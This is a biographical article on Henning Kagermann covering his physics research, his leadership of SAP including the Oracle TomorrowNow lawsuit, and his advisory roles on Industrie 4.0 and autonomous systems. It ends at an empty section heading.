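# Henning Kagermann: physicist, head of SAP, and adviser to the German government on technology

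## From theoretical physics to the SAP board, 1947 to 1998

Henning Kagermann (born 12 July 1947 in Braunschweig) is a German physicist and manager. He led SAP, the business software company in Walldorf near Heidelberg, from 1998 to 2009. From 2009 to 2018 he was president of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering sciences. He matters to German technology policy because he chaired, often for years, expert groups that advised the federal government on innovation, the digital factory and electric cars.

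### Physics in Munich and Braunschweig

Kagermann received his diploma, then the standard first degree in German physics, in experimental physics from LMU Munich in 1972. He then returned to his home town, Braunschweig, and switched to theory. According to KUKA, the robot maker whose Supervisory Board he later joined, he was an assistant and then senior assistant at the chair of theoretical physics at the Technical University (TU) of Braunschweig from 1973 to 1982. He wrote a thesis there for his doctorate, which he received in 1975, and another for his Habilitation, the German qualification that entitles its holder to teach independently at a university.

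Physics papers under his name begin in 1978, and most of them are about how a particle moves when the forces on it fluctuate at random. Nobody can predict the path of such a particle, so physicists work with probabilities, using a kinetic equation. The usual choice, the Fokker-Planck equation, commonly relies on the assumption that the force at one moment is unrelated to the force a moment later. Real forces stay similar for a period called the correlation time, during which a particle travels in a more or less straight line. It wanders in the way the Fokker-Planck equation describes only over much longer periods.

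Emmerich, Gerlich and Kagermann (1978), in *Particle motion in stochastic force fields*, derived a kinetic equation without starting from this assumption. They used the Stratonovich calculus, a set of rules for differential equations with random terms. Their equation looks like the Fokker-Planck equation but differs from it in an essential respect. Using charged particles in a fluctuating magnetic field as their test case, they warned that one should always expect the competing equations to differ significantly when the correlation time is not zero and the equations for the fluctuations are nonlinear. Kagermann (1981), in *Stochastic equations arising from test particle problems*, met a similar difficulty when he studied the motion of one marked particle among many others. A standard approximation gave more than one possible equation, and he showed that this ambiguity is characteristic of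 systems whose parts interact only weakly.

The applications ranged from hot gases to suspensions. In textbook theory, the heat conductivity of a plasma (a gas of charged particles) across a strong magnetic field is inversely proportional to the square of the field strength. Kagermann and Köhler (1980), in *Anomalous heat conductivity for a weakly ionized plasma in a strong magnetic field*, calculated a slower decline for fluctuations that stretch along the field lines. In that case conductivity is inversely proportional to the field strength itself, so doubling the field halves the conductivity instead of reducing it to a quarter. Kagermann and Köhler (1982), in *On the motion of nonspherical particles in a turbulent flow*, treated rigid, elongated or flattened particles, whose drifting and tumbling affect each other. They had to solve for both rates together, numerically.

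This was specialist work and few people cited it. The *Henning Kagermann* entry on the ranking site AcademicInfluence lists fifteen physics papers from between 1978 and 1985, and the most cited has fifteen citations. The list may not be fully reliable, since the same entry gives Bonn as the place of his doctorate, which contradicts his CVs. But the name, field and dates of the papers all fit.

Some biographies say Kagermann became a professor in 1980, but the Honda Foundation's *Curriculum Vitae of Dr. Henning Kagermann*, which accompanied his 2020 Honda Prize, gives 1985. The later date is the better one. The Honda Foundation gives his exact title as apl. Professor (*außerplanmäßiger Professor*), which is for scholars who have the Habilitation but do not hold a chair. Universities usually award it some years after the Habilitation, to people who have kept teaching. KUKA lists the Habilitation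 and the title as separate steps, in that order. An unsigned biography on IMDb, the film database, dates the Habilitation to 1980. It is a weak source, but that date would explain the mix-up, because the Habilitation, which confers the right to teach, is easily mistaken for the title of professor.

On this dating, Kagermann became a professor three years after he had left the university for industry, but he continued to teach physics and computer science, in Braunschweig and at the University of Mannheim, near Walldorf, until 1992. He also went on publishing for a time. *Memory effects in the motion of nonspherical Brownian particles* (Köster and Kagermann, 1985) extended the earlier work to particles whose present motion depends on their past. When Kagermann (2010) wrote an opinion column on materials research for *Physik Journal*, the magazine of the German Physical Society, the editors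 still introduced him as a theoretical physicist.

### What SAP sold in 1982

Five former IBM employees had founded SAP ten years before Kagermann arrived. One of them, Hasso Plattner, told the Computer History Museum (2012) that he had been a systems engineer at IBM for two years when his colleague Dietmar Hopp called him. Another founder, Klaus Tschira, had also studied physics, in Karlsruhe. According to SAP's biographies of the founders (2012), Tschira moved from basic systems to designing applications in 1982, mainly for personnel management.

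SAP reports 1982 revenue of DM 24 million and just over 250 corporate customers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It hired its 100th employee that year, and Kagermann recalls being about the 86th.

SAP's product is now called enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, a term that came into use only around 1990. The Rhein-Neckar-Zeitung, the regional newspaper, defines ERP as planning and managing staff, capital, equipment and materials so that a firm has them on time and in the amount it needs. The software covers purchasing, production, stock, sales, finance and personnel, and all these departments share one set of data.

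Through the 1960s and into the 1970s, most firms that used computers for their accounts worked in batches. Clerks collected paper slips, typists punched them onto cards, and the computer centre ran the cards overnight or at the end of the month. Each department tended to have its own program and files, so the warehouse and the bookkeepers could hold different figures for the same goods until someone reconciled them. SAP's founders instead wanted the computer to process each transaction as soon as a clerk entered it, and to update every affected record at once. The R in the names of SAP's products stands for "real time".

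Take a machine builder that has ordered 100 bearings. Its accountants carry bearings in the books at a standard price of DM 20 each, but the buyer has had to agree to DM 21. The lorry arrives, and a clerk at the gate counts the boxes and types in the order number and the quantity. From this one entry the program does the following:

- It raises the stock of bearings by 100, so that production planners can count on them.
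- It adds DM 2,000 to the value of inventory in the accounts, and enters DM 2,100 in a clearing account for goods that have come without an invoice.
- It books the remaining DM 100 as a price difference, where the cost controller can see the same day that bearings are running five percent over plan.

When the invoice comes, the program can compare it with the order and the count at the gate, empty the clearing account and record the debt to the supplier. Under batch processing, the controller might not have learned of the extra DM 100 until weeks later, after the month's accounts had closed.

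R/2, which SAP had launched in 1981, ran on a mainframe. One large computer held the program and the data, and staff sat at terminals that did little more than display text and send keystrokes. Mainframes were expensive and had little memory by later standards. In 1985, SAP's developers shared four of them with a combined 64 megabytes of main memory.

Its successor, R/3, split the work between machines in what engineers call a client-server arrangement. A personal computer on the desk (the client) drew the screens, while servers ran the program's logic and kept the data in a relational database, which stores information as linked tables. A goods receipt still ran through the books in much the same way. SAP began developing R/3 in 1987 and designed it for four versions of the Unix operating system. Customers could choose between hardware makers and add servers as they grew. In its account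 of the 1990s, SAP says this choice of hardware and the graphical screens attracted buyers, including small and medium-sized firms and the subsidiaries of multinationals.

### Cost accounting and the Executive Board

Kagermann started at SAP in software development, working on programs for cost accounting and controlling. In German firms, *Controlling* means management accounting, which involves planning what each department and product should cost, recording what it does cost, and explaining the difference. The Honda Foundation writes that he joined SAP "for project management and controlling", which could suggest that he supervised SAP's own budgets. But KUKA describes him as a senior manager in software development for the whole period from 1982 to 1991, which fits the other sources better.

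A firm's financial accounts serve outsiders, such as the tax office and the shareholders, and the law largely fixes their form. Cost accounts serve the managers, and each firm wants them cut differently. They also contain some awkward arithmetic, because departments serve each other. Suppose a factory's power station costs DM 60,000 a month to run and takes up a tenth of the repair shop's work, while the repair shop costs DM 30,000 and uses a fifth of the power. Neither full cost can come first, since each depends on the other:

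P = 60,000 + 0.1 R  
R = 30,000 + 0.2 P

The solution is about DM 64,300 for power and DM 42,900 for repairs. A student could work this out for two departments, but a firm that has to do it every month for several hundred needs software, and the software cannot start without reliable figures from purchasing, payroll and production. Shared data therefore mattered at least as much to the controllers as to the warehouse.

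The field was growing when Kagermann worked in it. In 1984 SAP hired 48 people, bringing its workforce to 163, largely to develop new modules for cost accounting (RK), production planning and human resources. New rules on financial reporting led to around 100 new orders for SAP's asset accounting program in 1986, and the company passed DM 100 million in revenue sooner than it had expected.

SAP's own figures give the scale of what followed.

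| Year | Revenue (DM million) | Employees |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1982 | 24 | about 100 |
| 1985 | 61 | over 250 |
| 1988 | 245 | 940 |
| 1991 | 707.1 | 2,700 |
| 1994 | 1,800 | 5,229 |
| 1997 | 6,020 | nearly 13,000 |
| 1998 | 8,500 | over 19,000 |

Between 1982 and 1991 SAP's revenue grew almost thirtyfold, or about 46 percent a year, and its workforce grew almost as fast. By 1998 revenue had risen another twelvefold but headcount only about sevenfold, even though SAP took on 6,500 people that year alone. This was probably partly because one more licence for a standard program costs its maker very little. SAP also relied on independent consulting firms to help customers install R/3, which kept some of the labour off its own payroll.

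In 1988 SAP became a stock corporation (*Aktiengesellschaft*, or AG) and went public in Frankfurt and Stuttgart, with 1.2 million shares at DM 750 each. German law requires an AG to have two boards. The Executive Board (*Vorstand*) manages the business. The Supervisory Board (*Aufsichtsrat*) appoints and oversees the members of the Executive Board and can dismiss them for good cause. Nobody may sit on both boards. American and British companies have a single board that oversees management, and the chief executive usually has a seat on it.

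Kagermann joined the Executive Board in 1991. A photograph from that year in SAP's company history shows him with four other members, Hopp, Plattner, Tschira and Hans-Werner Hector, all of whom were founders of the company. Kagermann had been there nine years and had come up through product development. He joined the board during the riskiest product change SAP had yet attempted. The company spent about a third of its revenue on research and development in 1989, and by the end of 1990 it had prototypes of two R/3 modules, financial accounting and materials management. It presented the first R/3 applications at the CeBIT trade fair in Hanover in 1991 and released the system in 1992.

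Outside reports suggest that Kagermann played a substantial part in this. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, wrote in 1998 that he had been responsible for developing R/3's financial and accounting applications and for international business development. The financial and accounting applications were central to R/3 because purchasing, sales and payroll all feed into the accounts. His role in international business is less clear. Hans Schlegel, SAP's head of international business, had a seat on the Executive Board from 1992, so Kagermann can hardly have run that side alone throughout. Most of SAP's growth came from outside Germany, where sales rose from nearly half of revenue in 1992 to 81 percent in 1997.

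R/3 also attracted companies that might have been expected to build their own systems. Around 1994, IBM, where SAP's founders had worked, was running its worldwide operations on R/3 under SAP's largest contract until then. Deutsche Telekom placed a larger order in 1995, for 30,000 workstations. According to Tech Monitor, SAP was larger in 1997 than its four nearest ERP rivals combined.

Peter Zencke joined Kagermann on SAP's Executive Board in 1993, and Claus Heinrich, Gerhard Oswald and Paul Wahl followed in 1996. In 1998 Hopp and Tschira moved from the Executive Board to the Supervisory Board, which appointed Kagermann co-CEO with Plattner.

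## Leading SAP, 1998 to 2009

Kagermann led SAP for eleven years but was its sole chief executive only from May 2003 to April 2008. Short biographies often wrongly extend that period to 2009. He shared the job with Plattner before it, and afterwards with Léo Apotheker, who had run SAP's global sales. Kagermann left in May 2009.

### With Plattner, 1998 to 2003

According to SAP, Plattner had shared the post with Hopp since 1997. Plattner and Kagermann divided the work. According to IndustryWeek's 1998 profile *Hasso Plattner*, Plattner drove software development, chaired the Americas division, ran the SAP Labs research centre in Palo Alto and spent about half the year in California. Kagermann was responsible for sales, customer relations, consulting and some strategic development projects. He was also finance chief until 2001, when Werner Brandt took over, according to SAP's company history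 *The e-business era*.

Plattner remained SAP's public face. In 1999 he announced mySAP.com, a strategy that linked SAP's ERP software to online trade, and predicted that running applications for customers on SAP's own servers would be part of "the future of software sales". Kagermann was later less enthusiastic about hosting.

McCright (2003) reported in *Plattner Steps Down at SAP* that Plattner would move to the Supervisory Board at the annual meeting on 9 May and replace Hopp as its chair. This left Kagermann solely responsible for daily operations, under a board chaired by his former partner. An SAP spokeswoman said Plattner would be much more involved than the chairman of an American company, and compared the pair to Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer at Microsoft. Kagermann later called the change from a founder-run to a manager-run company his biggest challenge. He said a manager has to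 follow the rules of the stock market more closely than a founder, "because it's not your money".

### The merger talks with Microsoft

SAP and Microsoft's unsuccessful merger talks became public in 2004 through a U.S. Department of Justice lawsuit to stop Oracle, SAP's main rival, from buying the software maker PeopleSoft. The department's evidence included internal Microsoft papers. One was a presentation for Microsoft's board about a company code-named Sagittarius, "the world's largest Enterprise application vendor", which is almost certainly SAP. In another exhibit, the reason for a deal is defensive, because Sagittarius might otherwise form closer ties with a third company, code-named Indus.

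This is Microsoft's account of its reasoning, and Kagermann's own part in the talks is less clear. At a press meeting in Palo Alto, reported in CRN's *SAP*, he said that a chief executive has to listen to every proposal at least once. He was explaining an earlier remark about takeovers in general, and was thinking of PeopleSoft's board, which he thought had behaved wrongly. When Plattner said in 2006 that a takeover of SAP was always possible, Kagermann tried to calm the excitement by saying that the main wave of mergers in the industry was over. By then SAP and Microsoft were selling a joint product, Duet, which linked Microsoft Office to SAP's programs.

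### The strategy of 2006

In a 2006 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Kagermann explained his plans, including what SAP called enterprise services. R/3 and its successors were tightly integrated, which kept the books consistent but made the software hard to change. SAP now wanted to divide it into services, each of which would do one business task and answer requests from other programs in a common format. A maker of bearings could, for example, let a customer's purchasing program call one service to check stock and then another to reserve the goods, while a haulier's program booked the lorry. The company could join these steps without rewriting the ERP system.

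This openness had limits. Customers and other software firms could build on top of SAP's platform, but SAP would not open up its internals, and nobody would be able to separate logistics from finance. If a customer connected another company's finance program and it had bugs, SAP's system would still hold a record of every message between the two, so the customer could prove what had happened.

When the interviewer said that SAP's software had a reputation for being complex, hard to install and inflexible, Kagermann agreed. Plattner had admitted in 1998 that he no longer used it because it was too complex. But Kagermann defended building integrated software first and making it flexible later. He had seen more flexible products fail because their users' accounts became inconsistent.

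Kagermann expected most growth to come from the platform and from mid-sized companies. These companies needed software that was simpler and cheaper to install and maintain, and SAP would have to learn to sell in volume. In 2006, companies with fewer than 2,500 employees already accounted for about 30 percent of SAP's €3.1 billion in licence revenue.

Kagermann also wanted growth to be "organic", meaning that SAP would develop most products itself. Oracle had bought PeopleSoft, its competitor Siebel and more than a dozen smaller firms. Kagermann argued that a company that buys customers this way must maintain several overlapping products for years, which splits its developers' attention. He made an exception for small purchases that filled gaps, and SAP had made more than ten of them the year before. His account did not fully match SAP's record, because in 2005 the company had also bid for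 Retek, a maker of software for retailers. Retek would have been SAP's largest purchase yet, but Oracle outbid it.

Kagermann gave his sharpest answer about Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, had declared locally installed software dead. Asked whether he accepted that companies would run their applications over the web in a browser, Kagermann said, "Never." He said Benioff had never installed software for an entire company or been liable for closing its books, whereas SAP's customers ran 95 to 98 percent of their business on SAP's programs. He was open to some hosting, and expected companies to keep strategic software on their own premises and rent the rest. In SAP's version, customers would share the program but each customer's data would be stored separately, which he conceded would cost slightly more than the usual hosted model.

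### How the strategy held up

The early results favoured him. *SAP's quiet achiever makes a big noise* (Financial Times, 2006) cites AMR Research's estimates of market share for ERP programs with more than one function. SAP's share had risen from 35 to 43 percent since Plattner handed over. Oracle and PeopleSoft together had 25 percent in 2003, but Oracle now had only 19 percent, even though it had spent about $19 billion on buying rivals. This is good evidence for Kagermann's view that customers gained through acquisitions do not necessarily stay. SAP's operating margin also rose, from 22 percent in 2002 to almost 28 percent in 2005.

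SAP grew steadily over this period, though far more slowly than during the R/3 boom. Revenue rose by about 10 or 11 percent a year, from €4.3 billion in 1998 to €8.5 billion in 2005 and, by the adjusted measure that eWeek quotes, €11.73 billion in 2008. The workforce grew by more than half between 1998 and 2003, to around 30,000, and was about 48,500 at the end of 2009, after job cuts. The *Financial Times* had reported a target of doubling the 2005 revenue by 2010. SAP was already growing much too slowly to meet this target when the financial crisis put it out of reach. Revenue fell 9 percent in 2009, to €10.68 billion.

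Much of the hiring took place abroad, which unsettled the German staff. Around 2006 some of them sought a works council, the elected body that represents employees under German law. SAP's top managers and most of its employees opposed the idea, and it took a court order to establish one. In ABC News' *Kagermann Reflects on His Years at SAP*, an interview from May 2008, Kagermann said that many people had not wanted the council and that it represented only some of the German staff, but that SAP had to respect the law and worked with the council.

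Kagermann's rule against large takeovers lasted little more than a year after the Wharton interview. In October 2007 SAP agreed to buy the French company Business Objects for €4.8 billion, which Kagermann called SAP's largest acquisition ever. Business Objects sold business intelligence software, which analyses a company's data and turns it into reports for managers. Kagermann had mainly objected to buying a rival's ERP customers and then having to maintain duplicate products, and he could claim that this purchase was consistent with that objection. But he had also said that SAP bought companies only where it was too slow to market or had no capabilities. SAP had been building reporting tools for managers since at least 1998, so the purchase meets that second condition only if those tools had not advanced fast enough.

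Kagermann's main attempt to reach mid-sized firms was Business ByDesign, SAP's first complete product for use over the web. InternetNews' *SAP Rolls ‘Game-Changing’ Dice After 2006 Stumble* reported that SAP would spend $300 million to $400 million on its mid-market plan over eight quarters, and warned investors that margins would suffer. Kagermann presented the product in New York in September 2007 as a "bold move". In April 2008, according to eWeek's *SAP Confirms Move to Co-CEO Roles, Kagermann's Exit*, he told reporters that Peter Zencke, a long-standing Executive Board member who was preparing to leave, could do so because "Business ByDesign is ready". This claim was premature, and the rollout fell behind schedule. The extra expense of keeping each customer's data apart mattered more here than it would have with large corporations, because a cheap product for thousands of small customers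 leaves little room for high running costs.

SAP's next leaders made cloud computing one of their three main investments in 2010, and the company later moved much of its business to the cloud. Plattner's 1999 prediction about the browser proved more accurate than Kagermann's "never". Kagermann's milder forecast, that companies would use both kinds of software side by side, held up for longer.

Kagermann was confident about the products he was leaving behind, saying in the May 2008 interview that SAP had a good portfolio for the next five to ten years. But in 2020 Plattner said that HANA, a database that works in a computer's main memory, which makes it much faster, had saved SAP by speeding up its ERP system. He and students at his institute in Potsdam had been developing what became HANA since 2006. They worked outside SAP because, he said, a big company finds it hard to do something radically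 different. Plattner was praising his own project, but if he was even partly right, SAP's 2008 portfolio had a serious gap.

### TomorrowNow and the Oracle lawsuit

Companies that license business software usually pay a yearly maintenance fee for corrections and updates. TomorrowNow, a small Texas company founded by former PeopleSoft employees, maintained PeopleSoft's programs for half of what Oracle charged. In January 2005, just as Oracle was taking over PeopleSoft, SAP's Executive Board, headed by Kagermann, approved the purchase of TomorrowNow. The price was $10 million, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Oracle Corp. v. SAP AG* (Fletcher, 2014). SAP planned to attract PeopleSoft's customers with cheap maintenance and then persuade them to switch to its own software. It estimated internally that such switches would bring in nearly $900 million in revenue over three years.

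TomorrowNow used its customers' passwords to download the updates it needed from Oracle's support site. The licence terms allowed each customer only the material it had paid for. Oracle sued in March 2007, alleging that TomorrowNow had downloaded in bulk and ignored these limits. Oracle later added the more serious charge that TomorrowNow kept copies of Oracle's programs on its own computers and used one customer's copy to produce updates for others.

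How much Kagermann knew is disputed. Oracle's *Fourth Amended Complaint* (2009) says that he and three board colleagues had received a confidential presentation by 7 January 2005, before the purchase. The presentation, which the complaint quotes, warned that Oracle was "very likely" to challenge TomorrowNow's access to PeopleSoft software and predicted legal action. Oracle also says that from June 2005 TomorrowNow prepared presentations for the board on "Project Blue", a plan to remove the copies from its computers, and that SAP let the plan lapse.

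A complaint gives only one side's case, and expecting a rival to sue does not prove that a company knows it is breaking the law. But SAP's own papers show that the board knew there was a problem to avoid. *Business Case TomorrowNow* (Oswald, 2004), a board presentation from February 2005 with the wrong year on its cover, mentions avoiding conflicts over PeopleSoft's intellectual property. It also sets out a plan to increase TomorrowNow's customers from 54 to 500 within the year.

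In April 2007 Kagermann said he had no intention of settling the lawsuit, which SAP saw as an attempt to stifle competition in maintenance, according to Tech Monitor. But on 3 July, according to ABC News' *SAP Admits to "Inappropriate Downloads" in Oracle Case*, he admitted that some downloads had been improper, expressed regret and said that SAP would consider a settlement. He put an SAP America executive in charge of TomorrowNow but kept its founder, Andrew Nelson, saying that Nelson did not appear to have known of the wrongdoing. Oracle later alleged that Nelson had helped design the whole system of copying.

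Kagermann also said that a "firewall" had kept the downloaded material away from SAP itself. Oracle disputed this too, saying that SAP had since admitted under oath that TomorrowNow had emailed it Oracle code. SAP closed TomorrowNow in 2008. TomorrowNow had 358 customers by then, fewer than SAP had hoped it would have by the end of 2005.

The case came to trial in November 2010, after Kagermann had left. SAP had accepted liability, so the jury had to decide only how much it owed. In videotaped testimony, Kagermann said TomorrowNow's use of Oracle's software was "not appropriate in all cases", according to Computerwoche's *Tensions rise over damages at Oracle-SAP trial*. SAP's lawyer told the court that SAP should have known about the infringement and had failed to stop it, but had not acted with intent (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*,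 2010). The jury foreman said afterwards that the jurors believed top executives had known all along, but the verdict dealt only with damages and did not settle what Kagermann knew.

SAP had estimated that it owed between $28 million and $41 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oakland jury decides SAP owes Oracle $1.3 billion* (2010). The jury based its $1.3 billion award on what Oracle would have charged for a licence. The trial judge threw out the award because the evidence for such a price was too speculative. In 2014 the appeal court agreed and gave Oracle a choice between a new trial and $356.7 million, which was more than 35 times what SAP had paid for TomorrowNow.

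### Handing over, 2007 to 2009

Shai Agassi had been a leading candidate to succeed Kagermann. He came to SAP in 2001, when it bought his company TopTier, and rose to head product development. In July 2006 Kagermann still would not say whether he would renew his contract, which was due to run out the next year. SAP then extended it into 2009, and Agassi left in March 2007. Asked a year later whether he missed Agassi, Kagermann said that one had to respect such decisions and that nobody at SAP was irreplaceable.

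Apotheker, the other main candidate, became deputy chief executive in 2007 and joint chief executive in April 2008. The Register (2008) quotes Plattner as saying that Kagermann had asked the Supervisory Board for this appointment, to prepare his successor. Kagermann argued that a year of joint leadership would reassure staff by showing them that the next chief executive supported the decisions SAP was already making. He also said SAP had become large enough to do without a technologist at the top.

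In 2008 SAP introduced a more expensive maintenance contract, which caused lasting anger. Kagermann shares responsibility because he was in office throughout that year, for most of it jointly with Apotheker, but it is unclear how far he pushed for the increase himself. The timing was awkward because SAP had spent three years telling Oracle's customers that they were paying too much for maintenance. In January 2010 SAP offered a much cheaper basic contract, which The Local describes as an attempt to soothe its customers.

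Kagermann's contract expired in May 2009. (DW's *SAP CEO quits* (2010) dates the end of the joint leadership to July, but SAP's usual chronology gives May.) Apotheker then led SAP alone for less than a year. On 7 February 2010 SAP (2010) announced that the Supervisory Board had agreed with him not to extend his contract and that he had resigned with immediate effect. The board returned to two chief executives, with Bill McDermott responsible for sales and Jim Hagemann Snabe for products, much as Kagermann and Plattner had divided the work in 1998.

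## President of acatech and adviser on industry and autonomous systems, 2009 to 2018

Kagermann became president of acatech in June 2009, a month after he left SAP. The academy had used that name only since 2002 and had been a national academy only since 2008. Over the next nine years as president, he also held a series of government advisory posts, and acatech's staff did much of the preparatory work for them.

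### How acatech works

acatech had about 600 members in 2021, all of them scientists from universities or companies. Its board and general assembly elect new members. They work in project groups, and the board must approve a group's study before acatech publishes it as a recommendation. A senate made up of the heads of large technology companies and research organisations advises on strategy. The federal and state governments jointly provide the basic funding, and companies and private donors add to it.

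The board elects two presidents, usually one from science and one from business. Kagermann, who came from business, served first alongside the soil scientist Reinhard Hüttl and from 2017 alongside Dieter Spath, an expert on the organisation of work.

This structure gives acatech access to people who know what companies can build, but those companies may also profit from its recommendations. Kagermann himself sat on the boards of BMW, Deutsche Post, Deutsche Bank, Munich Re and Nokia while he was president, according to the Honda Foundation. From 2009 to 2015 he was also the first chairman of EIT Digital, a European Union network for research, education and innovation in information technology.

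He handed over to Karl-Heinz Streibich, the outgoing chief executive of Software AG, on 8 May 2018, at the end of his second term. At the ceremony, Chancellor Angela Merkel called him the "voice and champion of the technological sciences" (acatech, *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues and expand the NPE*, 2018). She also promised to continue the Innovation Dialogue, whose steering committee he chaired, and to widen the remit of the electric car platform he led. Those promises are better evidence of his influence than praise at a farewell.

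### The Innovation Dialogue

Kagermann chaired this steering committee from 2010. It met in the Chancellery in a small group that included the chancellor, the ministers for research, economic affairs and finance, and the head of the Chancellery. A project office at acatech wrote a background paper on each topic beforehand so that everyone argued from the same facts.

acatech's *The Innovation Dialogue between the Federal Government, industry and science* lists the members from Merkel's last term. Sixteen people sat on the committee with Kagermann. About half ran companies, from BASF and Infineon to small firms such as the biotechnology company ChromoTek. Others led research organisations, including the Max Planck Society and Fraunhofer, and Reiner Hoffmann represented the trade unions. No consumer or environmental group had a seat. The government wanted independent advice, and these members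 did not work for it, but several led organisations that depend on federal research money.

The topics ranged from start-up funding to quantum technology. One was "disruptive innovations", meaning inventions that create new markets or overturn old ones. The committee discussed these with Merkel. Kagermann and two fellow members, the economist Dietmar Harhoff and the Max Planck president Martin Stratmann, then published a paper in 2018 proposing an agency to fund such projects. The government founded one, SPRIND, in Leipzig in 2019. Others were also calling for one, so the dialogue was probably one influence among several.

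Merkel's successor, Olaf Scholz, replaced the dialogue with a Future Council in 2022 but kept the format, including the meetings in the Chancellery and the acatech office that prepared them. The council ran until 2025, and its topics included biotechnology and generative AI. acatech's *Future Council of the Federal Chancellor* names Kagermann as chair of the steering committee in the text, but acatech president Thomas Weber in the list of members. The list seems newer, so Weber probably succeeded Kagermann. Under Friedrich Merz, the Chancellery now has a Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation, which first met on 6 November 2025 to discuss AI and defence, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2026).

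### Industrie 4.0

As an adviser, Kagermann is best known for Industrie 4.0, the German programme for linking machines, products and firms through the internet so that production can adapt itself. The programme originated in the Research Union (Forschungsunion), which advised the government on its research strategy from 2006 to 2013. Kagermann was the spokesman for the union's group on communications, which proposed the programme to the government early in 2011. That April, just before the Hanover industrial fair, he introduced the term to the public in an article for the engineers' weekly *VDI nachrichten*. His co-authors were Wolfgang Wahlster, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the research ministry.

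A working group led by Kagermann and Siegfried Dais of the engineering company Bosch then turned the idea into a plan. The final report, *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0*, lists Kagermann, Wahlster and Johannes Helbig of Deutsche Post as its authors. Merkel received it at the Hanover fair in April 2013.

They wanted to make it more efficient to produce varied goods. If a machine takes an hour to set up for a new part and then a minute to make each one, each part in a batch of 600 takes 1.1 minutes of machine time. A single part made to one customer's wishes takes 61 minutes, about 55 times as long. This is why factories make large batches of identical goods.

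In an Industrie 4.0 factory, the blank carries a chip or code that identifies the customer's order. The machine reads it, fetches the right program and changes its own tools. If this cuts the set-up time to one minute, the single part takes two minutes, less than twice as long as a part from the large batch. When a machine fails, the software can send the blank to another machine. SAP's programs had long recorded what a factory ordered, made and sold, but people still had to turn an order into machine settings, a step Industrie 4.0 was meant to automate.

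Much of the 2013 report concerns the conditions for such a factory. Machines from different makers can cooperate only if they exchange data in the same format, so common standards and a shared reference architecture came first among its eight areas for action. The others were:

- methods for managing complex systems
- fast and reliable broadband
- safety and protection against attack
- the organisation of work
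- training
- the legal framework
- more efficient use of resources

Industry associations set up the Plattform Industrie 4.0 in 2013 to continue the programme, and the government joined its leadership in 2015. In 2017 the economics and research ministries appointed Kagermann as the platform's Global Representative and Advisor, to discuss the programme with governments, scientists and companies in other countries.

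Critics have called Industrie 4.0 a slogan for changes that were already under way, and Kagermann's own account partly supports them. In a June 2017 talk to the German Ethics Council, recorded in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme* (2017), he attributed the recent wave of digitalisation to ideas that engineers had discussed for ten or fifteen years and that had become good and cheap enough for industry, rather than to significant technological breakthroughs. He recalled that at the CeBIT fair in 1997 he had shown Gerhard Schröder, then premier of Lower Saxony, an internet-connected cola machine that arranged its own refills. His account is a reasonable defence of the programme, because a fall in price can change an industry as much as an invention can. But it does not fit well with the "fourth industrial revolution" that his experts still announced in 2016.

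There was also little evidence of results. In January 2018, according to acatech's *Autonomous Systems* (2018), Kagermann said that Industrie 4.0 was already making customised products possible at mass-production prices. The example he had given the Ethics Council was an American company whose robot made gourmet burgers at fast-food prices, which is weak evidence about German factories. His expert group also reported that companies were bringing production back from low-wage countries, citing sportswear as one example. The best-known German case, Adidas's robot factory in Ansbach, closed in 2020.

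In the slides for his talk *Autonome Systeme in Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, Kagermann (2017) listed smaller firms' lack of money and skilled staff as a risk for autonomous production. The problem has lasted. At a meeting in June 2026, the computer scientist Susanne Boll noted that small and medium-sized firms produce almost half of Germany's economic output, but that relatively few companies had used AI on a large scale (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). This is only indirect evidence about Industrie 4.0, since a firm can connect its machines without using AI, but it suggests that the more ambitious version, in which the factory reorganises itself, remains rare among smaller firms.

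### The expert group on autonomous systems

The Hightech-Forum succeeded the Research Union as the government's adviser on research strategy. From 2015 to 2017 Kagermann was spokesman of its expert group on autonomous systems. The Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum autonome Systeme* (2016), the group's interim report, shows how closely industry was involved. Managers from Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and the electrical supplier Hager led the working groups on factories, transport and homes. A Fraunhofer researcher led the group on hostile environments, such as the deep sea and contaminated nuclear plants, and Wahlster led the group on technology. Holger Brackemann of the consumer testing organisation Stiftung Warentest handled social and legal questions.

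The Hightech-Forum's final report, *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*, defines a system as autonomous if it can reach a given goal independently, in a way that suits the situation, without human control or detailed programming. It has to perceive its surroundings through sensors, form a plan and carry it out. An automated system, by contrast, performs a fixed sequence of actions. Kagermann illustrated the difference with examples from his own household. His robot lawnmower was "dumb" because it followed a set course and left him to cut the edges, while a robot vacuum cleaner would map the room again after someone had moved the furniture. Because an autonomous system can adapt in this way, nobody can fully predict what it will do.

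The experts thought that a few basic rules were enough to begin with:

- Protecting people comes before protecting animals and property.
- If harm to people is unavoidable, the system should keep the risk of injury as low as possible and must not discriminate against any group.
- People must be able to take back control at any time.
- Malfunctions must leave a record that others can follow.

The experts saw difficulties with the rule on control. A system that switches itself off in an emergency may leave its user in danger, so it has to hand over in an orderly way and give the person enough time to prepare. They also did not want manufacturers to use the handover to escape responsibility for situations their product could not deal with. In medical emergencies, an unlimited right to take over could even prevent the system from helping. Kagermann gave the related example of a care robot, which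 may put out a patient's pills but must not force them on someone who refuses. He had no answer for patients who only half understand what they are doing.

Four of the group's eight recommendations returned to themes from 2013: technical standards, the legal framework, training, and the protection of data and computer systems. The group also asked for an early public dialogue, research on the underlying technologies, and closer cooperation between universities and companies. The remaining recommendation was to build up expertise in machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. The group wanted public bodies and companies to release anonymised data for training such programs, and it called for more research into making the programs' decisions understandable.

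Their forecasts were less reliable. They expected highly automated cars, which let the driver look away from the road for a time, to go on sale from 2020. Mercedes-Benz began selling such a system in Germany in 2022, and at first it worked only in slow motorway traffic. The interim report also cited an estimate that Industrie 4.0 could add about €270 billion to German output by 2025. That estimate depended on the programme succeeding, and it is hard to test because nobody knows how the economy would have grown without the programme.

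### Self-driving cars and machines that keep learning

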